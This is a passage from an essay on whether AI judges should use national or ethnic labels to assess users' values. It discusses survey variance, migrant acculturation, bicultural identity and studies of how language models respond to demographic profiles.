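| Views on science and technology | Country | 9% | 0.95 |
| Individualism | Country | 16.6% | 0.91 |
| Power distance | Country | 20.8% | 0.89 |
| Views on religion | Country | 26% | 0.86 |
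| Views on sexuality | Country | 31% | 0.83 |
| Power distance | Occupation | 50.1% | 0.71 |

To cut the error in half, a label would have to account for 75% of the variation, far more than any of these.

Comparing random pairs of people also shows the overlap. Suppose the averages of two countries are one standard deviation apart. That is a large gap, since with a share of 16.6%, only about one pair of countries in twelve would be so far apart if country averages follow a bell curve. If one person is picked at random from each country, the difference between them is 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91 × √2, or about 1.29. The person from the country with the lower average therefore scores higher in about 22% of pairs. For two countries at an average distance from each other, this happens in about 36% of pairs.

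The same arithmetic applies to the toy calculation about Mina, where answer A is better for anyone whose weight on directing their own life is above 0.57. Suppose individuals vary around the invented averages of 0.40 for South Korea and 0.70 for Canada with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each country, which makes the between-group share 20%. A judge that uses each country's average picks B for every Korean and A for every Canadian. Even though the averages are correct, that choice is wrong for about 28% of Koreans and 33% of Canadians.

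In this example, the label still helps a judge that knows nothing else. With equal numbers of Koreans and Canadians, a judge that used the midpoint of 0.55 for everyone would always pick B and be right about half the time. With the labels, it would be right 69% of the time. The improvement is large because the two averages fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If A were better only for people with a weight above 0.9, the judge would pick B for both countries and the label would make no difference.

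To decide whether a judge should use a label, the developer therefore needs to know the between-group share, how close the decision is, and whether the judge has better information.

### Replies on behalf of national culture

Some researchers, including Schwartz, who co-wrote the study of three datasets, accept these figures but reject the conclusion that national culture hardly matters. In *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture in Light of Empirical Findings* (2014), he describes culture as a system of norms outside the individual, which shapes a society's institutions and puts pressure on its members even if they don't share its values. On this view, Koreans can disagree about what children owe their parents and still share a culture, because they may all face the same expectations, including those who think the expectations are wrong.

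That is a good defence of the idea of a national culture, but accepting it means giving up the inference that localization needs to guess Mina's values. It does support the other use of culture, as evidence about her circumstances.

Robinson's own census data contain an influence of this kind. According to a Harvard Medical School news article, public health researchers later reanalyzed the data and found that illiteracy depended on a person's race, on whether the state had Jim Crow laws enforcing racial segregation, and on the combination of the two. White people were also less literate in states with such laws, though the effect on them was smaller. Someone who looked only at individual characteristics would have missed the effect of the laws. A judge can make a similar mistake if it avoids the ecological fallacy by ignoring where the user lives.

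Minkov and Hofstede (2012) defended national averages in a different way in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* They grouped regions by cultural values and found that regions of the same country tended to cluster together. If national borders were unrelated to cultural values, regions should have clustered just as readily with those of other countries.

This result is compatible with wide disagreement inside each country. If 16.6% of the variation among people lies between countries, as before, the other 83.4% lies within them. Taking the averages of random groups of 100 compatriots divides the variation within countries by 100, to about 0.8, but leaves the 16.6 between countries unchanged. About 95% of the variation among these averages therefore lies between countries. Regional averages could cluster almost perfectly by country even if individuals didn't. That would help a government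 choosing a policy for a region more than a judge assessing one user.

The same effect can mislead a developer who is testing whether a judge understands its users. Suppose the developer averages the judge's verdicts for each country, compares them with national survey averages, and finds a correlation of 0.9. The correlation could be that high even if the judge gave everyone in a country the same verdict and was often wrong about individuals. To check for this, the developer would have to compare the verdicts with what particular people in each country say serves them.

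Another reply is that surveys exaggerate disagreement within countries. People misread questions, tick boxes carelessly or answer differently from one week to the next. These errors make compatriots look more different than they are, but mostly cancel out in a country's average. If the errors are random, researchers can correct for them by dividing the observed share of variation that lies between countries by the measure's reliability, which is the fraction of recorded variation that reflects real differences between people.

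The correction can be large for single survey questions. If half of the variation in Hofstede's answers were error, the share would rise from 4.2% to 8.4%. For a longer questionnaire with a reliability of 0.7, a share of 17% would become 24%. But an observed share of 16.6% would reach one half only if two-thirds of the recorded variation were error. Taras and colleagues didn't make this correction, because most of the studies they pooled didn't report the necessary figures. But their data points were averages over many respondents, so much of the random error in individual answers had probably cancelled out.

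Errors can also work in the other direction. If people in one country tend to choose the ends of a scale and people in another the middle, the survey will show a difference between the countries that has nothing to do with their values. Fischer and Schwartz report ruling out such habits as an explanation of their results.

A last reply is that small differences can add up. Suppose two countries differ by half a standard deviation on each of sixteen traits. Someone guessing which of the two countries a person came from would be right 60% of the time using one trait, and 84% of the time using all sixteen if the traits were independent. Values are usually correlated, which weakens the effect. If each pair of traits had a correlation of 0.3, guesses using all sixteen would be right 67% of the time.

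So two cultures can be quite distinct overall while overlapping heavily on every trait. But this calculation is for inferring a person's country from their values, and the judge has to do the reverse. Knowing the country still shifts the judge's guess about any one trait by only half a standard deviation. Adding up traits would help the judge if the verdict depended on the total of many traits that all leaned the same way, but in the toy version of Mina's case it depends on a single weight.

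### Whether to tell a patient about cancer

Some differences between groups are much larger than usual. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall and colleagues, 1995) surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They were asked whether doctors should tell patients that they have metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread). Among African Americans, 88% said yes, as did 87% of European Americans, 65% of Mexican Americans and 47% of Korean Americans.

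Differences of a similar size appeared on related questions. Among European Americans, 69% said the patient should learn that the illness is terminal, compared with 35% of Korean Americans. Similarly, 65% of European Americans and 28% of Korean Americans said the patient should decide about life support. Korean Americans and Mexican Americans were more likely to think that the family should decide.

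Localizing to Korean Americans would hardly improve a judge's accuracy. A judge that assumed everyone wants full disclosure would be wrong about roughly half of them. A judge that followed the majority in each group would change its guess only for Korean Americans, from "tell" to "don't tell". That would raise its accuracy in this group from 47% to 53%, and in the whole sample from about 72% to 73%. The between-group share on this question works out at 14%, close to the figures for values in general, even though the highest and lowest groups are 41 percentage points apart.

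Views also differed within the Korean American and Mexican American groups, where older and poorer respondents were more opposed to telling the patient. The survey is three decades old and covered only people aged 65 and over, so it would be a poor guide to what someone of Mina's age wants. Its questions were also about patients in general, and someone might think that doctors should usually spare patients such news but still want to hear it themselves.

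Both errors are serious. A doctor can't take back a diagnosis that the patient didn't want to hear, and a patient who would have wanted to know but isn't told loses the chance to choose a treatment or settle their affairs. The gap between the groups is a good reason for a doctor to find out in advance how much a patient wants to know and whether relatives should be present. If a Korean American user asks a chatbot how to handle her father's test results, suggesting that she first ask him these questions would suit him whether he belongs to the 47% or the 53%.

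## Which culture is a migrant or a person of mixed background judged by?

Blackhall and colleagues assigned each of their Los Angeles respondents to one of four ethnic groups. A judge that localizes must likewise assign each user to a group before it can look up an average. This can fail for someone like Mina, who has a good claim to both Canada and South Korea. In the toy calculation, answer A won under the Canadian average and answer B won under the South Korean average.

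Many people are in her position. UN DESA's *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025), from the UN department that tracks population, counted 304 million international migrants in 2024, up from 154 million in 1990. The *World Migration Report 2026* from IOM, the UN's migration agency, still uses that figure. Migrants' share of the world's population rose from 2.9% to 3.7% over the same period, according to Destatis' *304 million migrants worldwide*. The UN goes by country of birth where it can, so the total includes people who moved as babies but leaves out a child born in Toronto to a Korean mother and a Ghanaian father.

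### Four ways of living with two cultures

Acculturation is psychologists' term for the changes people go through when they live in contact with another culture. The best-known model, by the psychologist John Berry, classifies people by whether they want to keep their original culture and whether they value relations with the wider society. *Berry's Model of Acculturation*, a textbook page from Maricopa Community Colleges, sets out the four resulting strategies: integration for people who do both, marginalization for those who do neither, separation for those who keep only their original culture, and assimilation for those who adopt only the new one.

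A judge could ask Mina the questions in Berry's model, then apply a Canadian standard if she has assimilated or a Korean one if she has separated. If she has integrated, both standards apply, and they rank the two answers to her question in opposite orders. If she rejects both cultures, neither standard applies. The model is therefore least useful for people who hold on to two cultures, the people a judge most needs help with. Maricopa Community Colleges also note that the same person may separate at home and assimilate in public, and Mina's question concerns both her parents and a job.

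Critics doubt that the four strategies are a sound classification. Rudmin, in *Debate in science*, objects that researchers treat them as mutually exclusive but measure them with scales that let a respondent agree with several. Researchers also measure biculturalism with questions that ask about two things at once. A woman asked whether she enjoys having both Korean and Canadian friends can't easily reply that she enjoys only the Korean ones. Rudmin would measure attachment to each culture separately and calculate biculturalism from the results. He adds that much published but rarely cited data cast doubt on the claims that minorities prefer integration and benefit from it. If he is right, a judge shouldn't favour answer B merely because a compromise between Mina and her parents looks like integration.

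People may not be free to choose a strategy either. *Acculturation and Psychopathology* (Ferguson, Causadias and Simenec, 2023) describes sociological work on "segmented assimilation", in which race shapes the paths open to immigrant groups and where those paths lead. If Mina says she keeps apart from other Canadians, she may be describing how they treat her rather than how she wants to live. The paper also reports that many anthropologists gave up studying acculturation because they objected to its colonial assumptions.

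### How far migrants' values move

Perhaps a judge could skip the strategies and estimate what values migrants end up with. Rudnev (2013), in *Value Adaptation to a New Social Environment*, used the European Social Survey for 2002 to 2010 to study 11,220 people who had moved between European countries. He found that the country where they lived mattered more to their values than their country of birth. He had expected the reverse, because many psychologists think that values settle in early adulthood.

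| What varies among migrants | Due to country of birth | Due to country of residence | Due to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change (independence, novelty) | 2% | 12% | 86% |
| Conservation (security, tradition, conformity) | 2% | 14% | 84% |
| Self-transcendence (concern for others) | 2% | 6% | 92% |
| Self-enhancement (success, power) | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| Self-expression (trust, tolerance, political activity) | 4% | 25% | 71% |

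The difference between the two countries was significant for everything except self-enhancement. But knowing both countries would still tell you little about a particular migrant. Averages hide this, as they did in Robinson's census data. When Rudnev grouped migrants by country of residence, their average self-enhancement correlated at 0.90 with that of natives, although country of residence accounted for only 5% of the variation among individual migrants.

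*Value Adaptation Among Intra-European Migrants* (Rudnev, 2014), the journal version of the study, concludes that migrants' values are highly likely to change after they emigrate. The data can't establish that, because the survey didn't question the same people before and after they moved. Migrants may have chosen countries that already suited them. Most also answered in the same language as the natives around them, while people in their country of birth answered in another, which could make migrants' values look closer to their neighbours' than they are.

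Rudnev responds to the worry about choice by arguing that over 90% of the migrants moved before they were 15, so the decision was usually their family's. His sorting rule doesn't support that figure. It identifies late movers only among people aged 35 or under, so a 50-year-old who arrived last year is counted as having moved as a child. Many of the migrants may therefore have chosen their new country as adults.

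Some of immigrants' values seem to change faster than others. Suárez and Hannikainen (2025), in *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants’ value assimilation*, also analysed later rounds of the same survey, with 20,796 immigrants in 27 EU countries. After controls for age, gender and education, immigrants scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than natives on conservation and about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on self-enhancement. Both gaps were smaller among immigrants who had spent more of their lives in the host country. Openness and self-transcendence showed no such convergence.

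The share of life spent in the host country had a standardized effect of −0.105 on the conservation gap, which means it accounts for about 1% of the variation in that gap. Knowing how long Mina has lived in Canada would therefore hardly improve a judge's guess about how much she values tradition.

Even two questions about the same subject can give different results. In *Are they acculturating?*, Röder and Mühlau (2014) compared views on whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, and whether a woman should be prepared to cut down on paid work for her family. They estimated that immigrant women who had lived in their new country for 35 years answered the first question like native women, wherever they came from. On the second, women from countries with high gender inequality still held more traditional views after 35 years, and recent and long-settled immigrant men hardly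 differed. Mina's dilemma is closer to the second question, on which views changed more slowly, because it sets paid work against family, though her duty is to her parents and not to a husband or children.

The results for the next generation also count against judging people of mixed background by an average of their parents' cultures. Röder and Mühlau found that people with two immigrant parents mostly didn't differ significantly from natives. People with one immigrant and one native parent were, if anything, more egalitarian than natives, so an average of the two cultures would have misjudged them. The study had only 1,430 people with two immigrant parents, though, and could have missed modest differences between them and natives.

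Results also differ between studies. Galli and Russo found limited convergence between migrants' and natives' attitudes towards immigration from the first generation to the second, while *Losing empathy with assimilation* (Ladini, 2025) found strong evidence of assimilation in a different European survey. A developer setting a rate at which migrants move from one standard to the other would need a separate one for each subject, and might not find agreement on any of them.

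*Muslim Integration into Western Cultures* (Inglehart and Norris, 2009) used surveys from 1981 to 2007 to compare 20 Islamic countries with 22 Western ones on gender equality, sexual morality, religion and democracy. On average, the values of Muslims living in the West fell about halfway between those of the two groups. This suggests a seemingly simpler rule, which is to judge migrants by the midpoint between their two cultures. For Mina, the weight on directing her own life would be 0.55, midway between the invented averages for South Korea and Canada, and B would win.

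But a group can average 0.55 without any member being near 0.55. Half the Korean-born adults in Toronto might be at the Korean average and half at the Canadian average, and B would suit only the first half.

Inglehart and Norris also suspect that the halfway result partly reflects who migrates, because people who already sympathize with Western culture are more likely to move to Western countries. They didn't measure this, but there is some historical evidence of such selection. In *Those Who Stayed* (2019), the economist Anne Sofie Beck Knudsen found that individualists were more likely to emigrate from Scandinavia between 1850 and 1920. She used uncommon first names as a sign of individualism, which is an indirect measure, and Mina's circumstances are very different from those of Scandinavian farmers a century ago. Still, the South Korean average describes people who live in South Korea,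 and those who emigrate may have differed from them before leaving.

### One person, two sets of answers

Research on bicultural people, who have absorbed two or more cultures, suggests that a migrant may not have just one set of values. Bicultural people need not be migrants. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* applies the term to a group that many developers would treat as having a single culture.

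*Multicultural Minds* (Hong, Morris and colleagues, 2000) reports the classic experiment. Earlier studies had found that Americans tend to explain behaviour by internal causes such as character, while Chinese people give more weight to outside pressure. Hong and her colleagues showed students in Hong Kong American images such as Superman, Chinese images such as the Great Wall, or neutral pictures. The students then saw a drawing of one fish swimming ahead of a group and judged whether it was leading the others or being chased by them. Those who had seen Chinese images leaned more towards the chase, the outside cause, than those who had seen American images, and the neutral group fell in between. Psychologists call this shift cultural frame switching.

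Bicultural people don't all switch in the same direction when they see a cultural cue. In *Negotiating Biculturalism* (2002), Verónica Benet-Martínez and colleagues measured bicultural identity integration, or how far people see their two cultures as compatible, among Chinese Americans. Participants who saw their cultures as compatible gave more internal explanations after seeing American icons. Those who felt a conflict between them gave fewer, as if resisting the cue. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Switching* reports the first result as if it applied to all the participants. A 2006 follow-up by Cheng, Lee and Benet-Martínez found that the difference between the two groups also depended on whether the images had positive or negative associations.

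These follow-ups support the basic idea, but two of the three researchers on the 2006 study had also worked on the 2002 one, and each new condition makes the effect harder to predict. Effects of brief exposure to pictures have a poor record elsewhere in psychology. An earlier study had reported that seeing an American flag makes people's politics more conservative, but the Many Labs project (2014), which repeated 13 findings with more than 6,000 participants, found no sign of this. That was a different claim, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on experiments that used a few icons and a drawing of fish.

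Language is a stronger cue, and more relevant to a chatbot. In *Language and the Bicultural Self* (2002), Ross, Xun and Wilson randomly assigned Chinese-born students in Canada to describe themselves in Chinese or in English. Those who wrote in Chinese mentioned their group memberships more often and agreed more with Chinese cultural views than those who wrote in English, who resembled students born in Canada. Because the language was assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by more traditional students choosing to write in Chinese.

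Mina might therefore give her career a weight of 0.62 when she writes in English from the office, and 0.52 when she writes in Korean from her parents' kitchen. A judge that accepted the weight in each message would rank A first for the English message and B first for the Korean one. Both messages may be sincere, since each setting may remind her of things she cares about but forgets in the other. Together, the two messages would show a judge that her decision is close.

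Verdicts may change with language even when the users don't differ. Anthropic's study of Claude found that a model's own values also vary with the language of the conversation. A developer could test for this by translating one of Mina's messages into both languages and comparing the verdicts. Any difference would come from the judge or the translation.

### Who decides which affiliation matters

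If Mina's two cultures favor different choices, someone has to decide how much each matters. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in *Identity and Violence* (2006) that this is up to the person concerned. He objects to treating people as members of one group above all, usually a religion or a civilization. The same woman can belong to a nation, a faith, a profession and a political party without contradiction. How much each matters depends on what she is deciding, and when they conflict she has to reason about their importance. Mina may also be an engineer, a younger sister and a member of a choir. For this decision, being an engineer who rarely gets offers like this one may matter more than being Korean or Canadian.

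Communitarian philosophers, who think that communities partly make people who they are, reply that Sen exaggerates the role of choice. Michael Sandel argues in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) that people discover some attachments in themselves rather than choose them. Alasdair MacIntyre similarly argues in *After Virtue* (1981) that people start out as somebody's child and as members of a particular community, with debts and obligations they never agreed to. Mina didn't choose her parents, and she can't stop being their daughter by deciding that other things matter more.

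Sen accepts that choice of identity has limits, and that other people can force an identity on someone or withhold one. Suárez and Hannikainen give an example of withholding. Nancy Holten, born in the Netherlands, moved to Switzerland as a child, spoke Swiss German and raised two children there. She also campaigned for animal rights and against traditions such as cow bells. Switzerland gives local residents a vote on citizenship, and her application failed twice on the grounds that she hadn't integrated into the Swiss way of life. A judge that used her neighbours' idea of who is Swiss would have treated her as Dutch after thirty years in the country.

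Sen's main answer to the communitarians is that discovering an attachment doesn't settle how much it should count against others. This seems right for Mina, who can't choose whether to be a daughter but still has to decide what being one requires when a job is at stake. The communitarian view also gives a judge less guidance for migrants than for people who have stayed in one place. If Mina came to Canada as a child, she chose neither her birth in Seoul nor her upbringing in Toronto, so she has unchosen ties to both. The communitarians do have a point against any judge that treats family as one preference among many, to be dropped whenever something else scores higher. A judge can respect that point by taking Mina seriously if she says she feels bound to her parents, even if she wishes she didn't.

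### More precise labels

A developer could use the label "Korean Canadian" instead of choosing between Korea and Canada, but that label could cover people who arrived last year, people whose grandparents emigrated, and children of mixed marriages. Suppose the average weight is 0.55 for Korean-born adults and, in line with Röder and Mühlau's results for the second generation, 0.68 for those born in Canada. If the group contains six immigrants for every four people born in Canada, its average is 0.60 and A wins. If the developer counts only immigrants, B wins. Mina's verdict therefore depends on how the developer defines the category, and she will never see that definition.

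Each detail added about a migrant, such as her gender, age or education, leaves fewer people from whom to calculate an average. The 5,208 first-generation immigrants in Röder and Mühlau's study fell into 775 combinations of origin and destination, or about seven people each. The researchers could still estimate general patterns by analysing all the groups together, but seven people are far too few to set a standard for one group. When Rudnev calculated averages by country, he dropped countries with fewer than 40 migrants.

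The table is based on an invented survey that includes 200 Korean-born adults in Toronto. It assumes that their weights have a standard deviation of 0.30, as in the earlier example, and that each new detail explains 5% of the remaining variation. The standard error is the typical error in a group's average from surveying only some of its members.

| Label | People surveyed | Spread within the group | Standard error of the average |
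|---|---|---|---|
| Korean-born adults in Toronto | 200 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Women among them | 100 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| With a degree | 10 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| With no brothers | 4 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

People in the last row's group disagree almost as much as those in the first row's, but the uncertainty in the average is more than six times as large. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty. A developer would need about 750 people with the same label to be reasonably sure that an average of 0.55 was really below the threshold of 0.57. Statisticians can also use data from similar groups, for instance by assuming that age makes the same difference among Koreans as among other immigrants. But neither method reduces the disagreement within the group. Even if the developer knew that the average was exactly 0.55, a judge that picked B for everyone would be wrong about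 47% of the group.

Suppose Mina writes that she wants the job and that her parents will forgive her for taking it. But her father is having medical treatment until the spring, and she interprets for him at the hospital. After that, her sister will be back in Toronto. Given this, answer B serves her better because it suggests a later start date, though its two-year limit may be unnecessary. A survey could include her birthplace, age and degree, but it would be unlikely to ask about her father's appointments or her sister's return. A label with enough of these details would fit only Mina, and the developer would have to get the data from her.

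## What happens when a model is told which group a user belongs to?

The calculations so far assumed a judge that has the correct average for each group and uses it as a statistician would. A language model has only what it learned about Koreans or Canadians in training, and a developer can't see how it combines that with a label in the prompt. Researchers have therefore compared models' answers with and without labels. In most of these experiments, the model answers survey questions in place of a person, because researchers can then check its answers against the person's own.

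### A profile and 55 questions

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, took the profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and their answers to 55 questions. Seven language models answered the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the model had no information about the person. In the second, the prompt listed demographic facts such as age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, the model saw a conversation in which the supposed user asked a chatbot for career or investment advice and mentioned the same facts along the way.

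The study measures accuracy as the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over all 1,000 people. A score of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly from question to question, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The other main measure is homogenization, a model's tendency to place people closer to their group's typical answers than they really are. Zhong and colleagues defined a group's centre as its median answer to each question, then measured how far the model's answers and the person's own answers were from that centre. The homogenization rate is the percentage of people for whom the model's answers are closer. The researchers calculated it separately for groups based on each of six attributes and averaged the results. For a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another real member of the group. The rate was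 then about 50%, since either member is equally likely to be closer to the centre.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career / investment conversation | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
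| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. The gains were large for QwQ-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which did badly without a profile, and small for the other three. GPT-5.1 improved from 0.584 to 0.613, but for 80.8% of people, its answers were closer to the group's centre than the person's own answers were.

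Without a profile, GPT-5.1 gives the same answers for all 1,000 people, yet they correlate at 0.584 with what each person said. That is more surprising than the improvement of 0.029 from adding the profile. Most of the initial correlation must come from patterns that people share, such as rating family as more important than politics. Part of it may come from the answer scales, since some questions run from 1 to 4 and others from 1 to 10. That difference alone would produce some correlation unless the researchers first put the answers on a common scale.

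### Is the pull towards the group an error?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models given a profile replace the individual with a stereotype. But a predictor given only a group label should move its predictions towards the group's average, because that is its best guess.

Suppose again that the weight Koreans put on directing their own lives averages 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A judge that guesses 0.40 for everyone is always at the centre of the group, so its homogenization rate is 100%. A judge that uses the weight of a randomly chosen Korean as each guess has a rate of 50%, like the human baseline, but its typical error is 0.42 instead of 0.30. In Mina's case, the second judge would pick the wrong answer for about 41% of Koreans, compared with the 28% calculated earlier for the first. A sensible guess from a label should therefore produce a homogenization rate well above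 50%.

The pull becomes an error when someone treats the guess as the person's own values. A careful judge would keep the spread of 0.3 alongside the average of 0.40, and would revise its guess once Mina said something about herself. If the developer discards the spread and keeps only the judge's verdict, a chatbot that sees the label "Korean" in training will learn to give answer B to everyone with that label. Homogenization is also a problem for anyone who uses a model to simulate a population, because the simulated people will disagree less than real people do.

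To check that the models were responding to the profiles, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the homogenization rate each time. For five models, including GPT-5.1, the real rate was significantly higher than the shuffled rates on all six attributes, so their answers had moved towards the person's own group and not just towards middling answers. This is good evidence that the models used the profiles, but it doesn't show that they used them badly, or that accuracy rose only because of the shift towards the group, as the paper claims.

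Zhong and colleagues also point to Qwen2.5-7B, which became less accurate when given a profile but still homogenized 69.4% of people. The pull didn't help in that case. However, the shuffling test was significant for only three of the six attributes, so much of the pull may have been towards answers typical of people in general.

The distance between different groups' centres, which the paper gives less attention, is better evidence of stereotyping. If a model predicts well, the groups in its answers should be about as far apart as they are in the survey. When given profiles, Qwen2.5-72B placed the groups 46% further apart than they are in the survey, DeepSeek-V3 40% further and QwQ-32B 77% further. GPT-5.1 placed them 5% closer together. A judge that exaggerated the differences by 46% would turn the hypothetical gap of 0.30 between Koreans and Canadians into one of 0.44. Its guesses would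 be too extreme for both groups, even if it had their order right.

Labels explain only a modest part of how people differ, so guesses based on them should vary much less than people do. Within a group, GPT-5.1's answers varied 55% as much as real people's, which Zhong and colleagues count as a sign of compression. But for best guesses to vary even that much, the rest of the profile would have to explain about 31% of the variation within the group (0.554 squared), which is already a lot. QwQ-32B's answers varied slightly more than real people's, so by this measure it appears to preserve individuality best, but no profile of this kind could support the distinctions it drew.

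### What a conversation changes

When a conversation replaced the profile, homogenization fell from an average of 66.2% to 43.8%, with a drop in all seven models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact label triggers a stereotype, while details scattered through a conversation help override it.

But GPT-5.1 also became less accurate. It scored 0.584 with no information about the person, 0.574 after an investment conversation and 0.539 after a career conversation. Its answers were further from the group's centre but no closer to the person. Three other models also did worse with either kind of conversation than with no information. Qwen2.5-72B, which had by far the highest homogenization rate in conversation, was the most accurate of the seven. Comparing the conditions slightly favours the one without information, because the researchers used each model's most common answer over 20 attempts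 there, which removes random variation that may remain in the others.

The way the researchers made the conversations probably explains much of the result. GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the demographic profile. In one example, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks which short courses would raise his pay fastest, a question the real survey respondent never asked. GPT-5 made up the details that weren't in the profile, so they could match the respondent's values only by chance. The instructions also differed, because the model had to give personalized answers as a chatbot when it had a profile, but answer from the user's perspective after a conversation.

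A model can also have a low homogenization rate because it answers at random, since random answers are usually far from any group's centre. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest rate with a profile, was also the least accurate model in that condition. The rate measures how many people a model moves towards the centre, not how far. When Zhong and colleagues measured the average distance, five of the seven models pulled people towards the centre more strongly in conversation than with a profile.

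Conversation length affected the models differently. In a test with 200 users, GPT-5.1's rate was 81.3% with a profile, 85.1% after one turn of conversation and 80.5% after three, but only 23.6% after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, from 78.7% to 36.6%, and Qwen2.5-72B's was still 72.9% after five turns. The researchers didn't test four turns or report accuracy at each length. GPT-5.1 may have begun to adapt to the individual after the third turn, or may just have given more unusual answers.

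They then tested four of the models on 80 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between chatbots and people from many countries. For three models, answers based on the conversation were significantly further from the group centres than answers based on a profile. GPT-5.1's average distance, for example, rose from 1.78 to 1.98. The change was not significant for Llama-3.1-70B. This check avoids relying on invented users, but it measures only distance from the group, so it can't show whether the models understood these people better.

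A smaller trial shows how that measure can mislead. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a profile plus statements drawn from the person's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. Homogenization rose from 81.4% to 93.3%, which they present as a warning about chatbots that remember their users. But a personalizing judge needs to know what a person values. Without an accuracy figure, we can't tell whether the statements made GPT-5.1's answers better or worse.

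Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that 80 conversations are few, that all the questions were in English, and that they studied only career and investment advice. They list family values among the subjects still to test, so the results may not apply to Mina's case.

### Three ways to mention a country

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested how much the wording of the prompt matters. They put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models, in seven languages and for thirteen countries. In one version of the prompt, the user mentioned their country, as in "I am from Egypt". In another, the researchers gave the model a persona by telling it to answer as if it came from Egypt. In a third, they asked it how someone from Egypt would answer. For comparison, they also had the models answer in the local language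 with no mention of a country.

The researchers measured the distance between each answer and the distribution of answers from people in the country. They subtracted this distance from the distance for the same model's answer to the plain English question. A positive score means the prompt brought the model closer to the country's answers.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Persona | Third person |
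|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking about a third person worked best for every model except Claude, for which the wording hardly mattered. Gemini's score leaves out the 21% of questions it gave no usable answer to.

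Mentioning the user's country often changed the answers without bringing them closer to that country's answers. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.166 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, but their distance from the country's answers shrank by only 0.007. This version of the prompt still asks for the model's own view, not an adapted one, so the result isn't necessarily a failure. But it is a problem for a developer who adds "the user is from South Korea" to a judge's prompt and assumes that the judge will apply Korean values, because the label may change the verdict in some other way. It would be safer to ask the judge to predict explicitly how people in the user's country see the matter, and to keep that prediction separate from the verdict about the user.

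The forecasts were best where countries differ in well-known ways. All four models improved most on religion, and GPT-5.4 did particularly well for Jordan. Results were weakest for the United States, Great Britain and French-speaking Canada, where Qwen3-235B's forecasts were further from the survey than its answers to the plain English question. Trust in institutions was also hard to forecast, and GPT-5.4 underestimated the high level of trust in China. Three smaller models built for Arabic, Russian or Hindi did no better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini at forecasting for the countries they cover. South Korea was not in the study.

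These scores don't measure how well a model understands individuals. A single answer can't match a whole spread of answers, so even a perfect forecast is some distance from them. On questions with ordered answers, the country's median answer gets the best possible score. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore reward the same movement towards the centre that Zhong and colleagues count against a model. A model that guesses what a typical member of the group would say could produce both results.

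### Who is close to a model's default answers?

Whether a label is worth adding also depends on how well a model's default answers fit the user. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of ten commercial models with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. The models had no information about the respondents. The researchers scored how close each model's answers were to each person's, from 0 to 1, across a set of questions about values and opinions.

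The models' answers were closest to those of richer, better-educated and less religious people, and of people in Scandinavia and central Europe. The average scores for Sweden and Bulgaria differed by 0.09, more than those for any two groups defined by religion, income or another social characteristic. Among religious groups, Protestants had the highest scores and Muslims the lowest. Reweighting each country's sample to match the whole survey in age, education, income and so on hardly changed the gaps between countries, so those gaps don't arise just because some countries have more graduates or fewer believers.

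Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics together explained about the same amount or less. Country and these characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%, so neither could replace the other, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

Narrow labels leave too few people to calculate an average from. Wightman and colleagues found that combinations of characteristics added little beyond the separate effect of each one. If that also held for the values themselves, a developer could estimate the effects of age and education separately, without surveying every combination.

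Country mattered less for most models when the researchers used only 21 questions about personal values, in which respondents say how similar they are to a person described. The full set also included questions about opinions on subjects such as European unification and adoption by gay couples, which may reflect a country's politics and media. Mina's decision is more like the personal questions, so these results give less support for judging her by a country.

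The scores measure how far a person's views are from a model's answers, but not in which direction. Two people can be equally far from a model because one is much more religious than its answers suggest and the other much less. The scores also favour cautious answers, because an answer in the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's, though it may not express what anyone in particular thinks. Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to choose the middle of the scale, had the highest average score of the ten models, at 0.745.

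### Judges with a label

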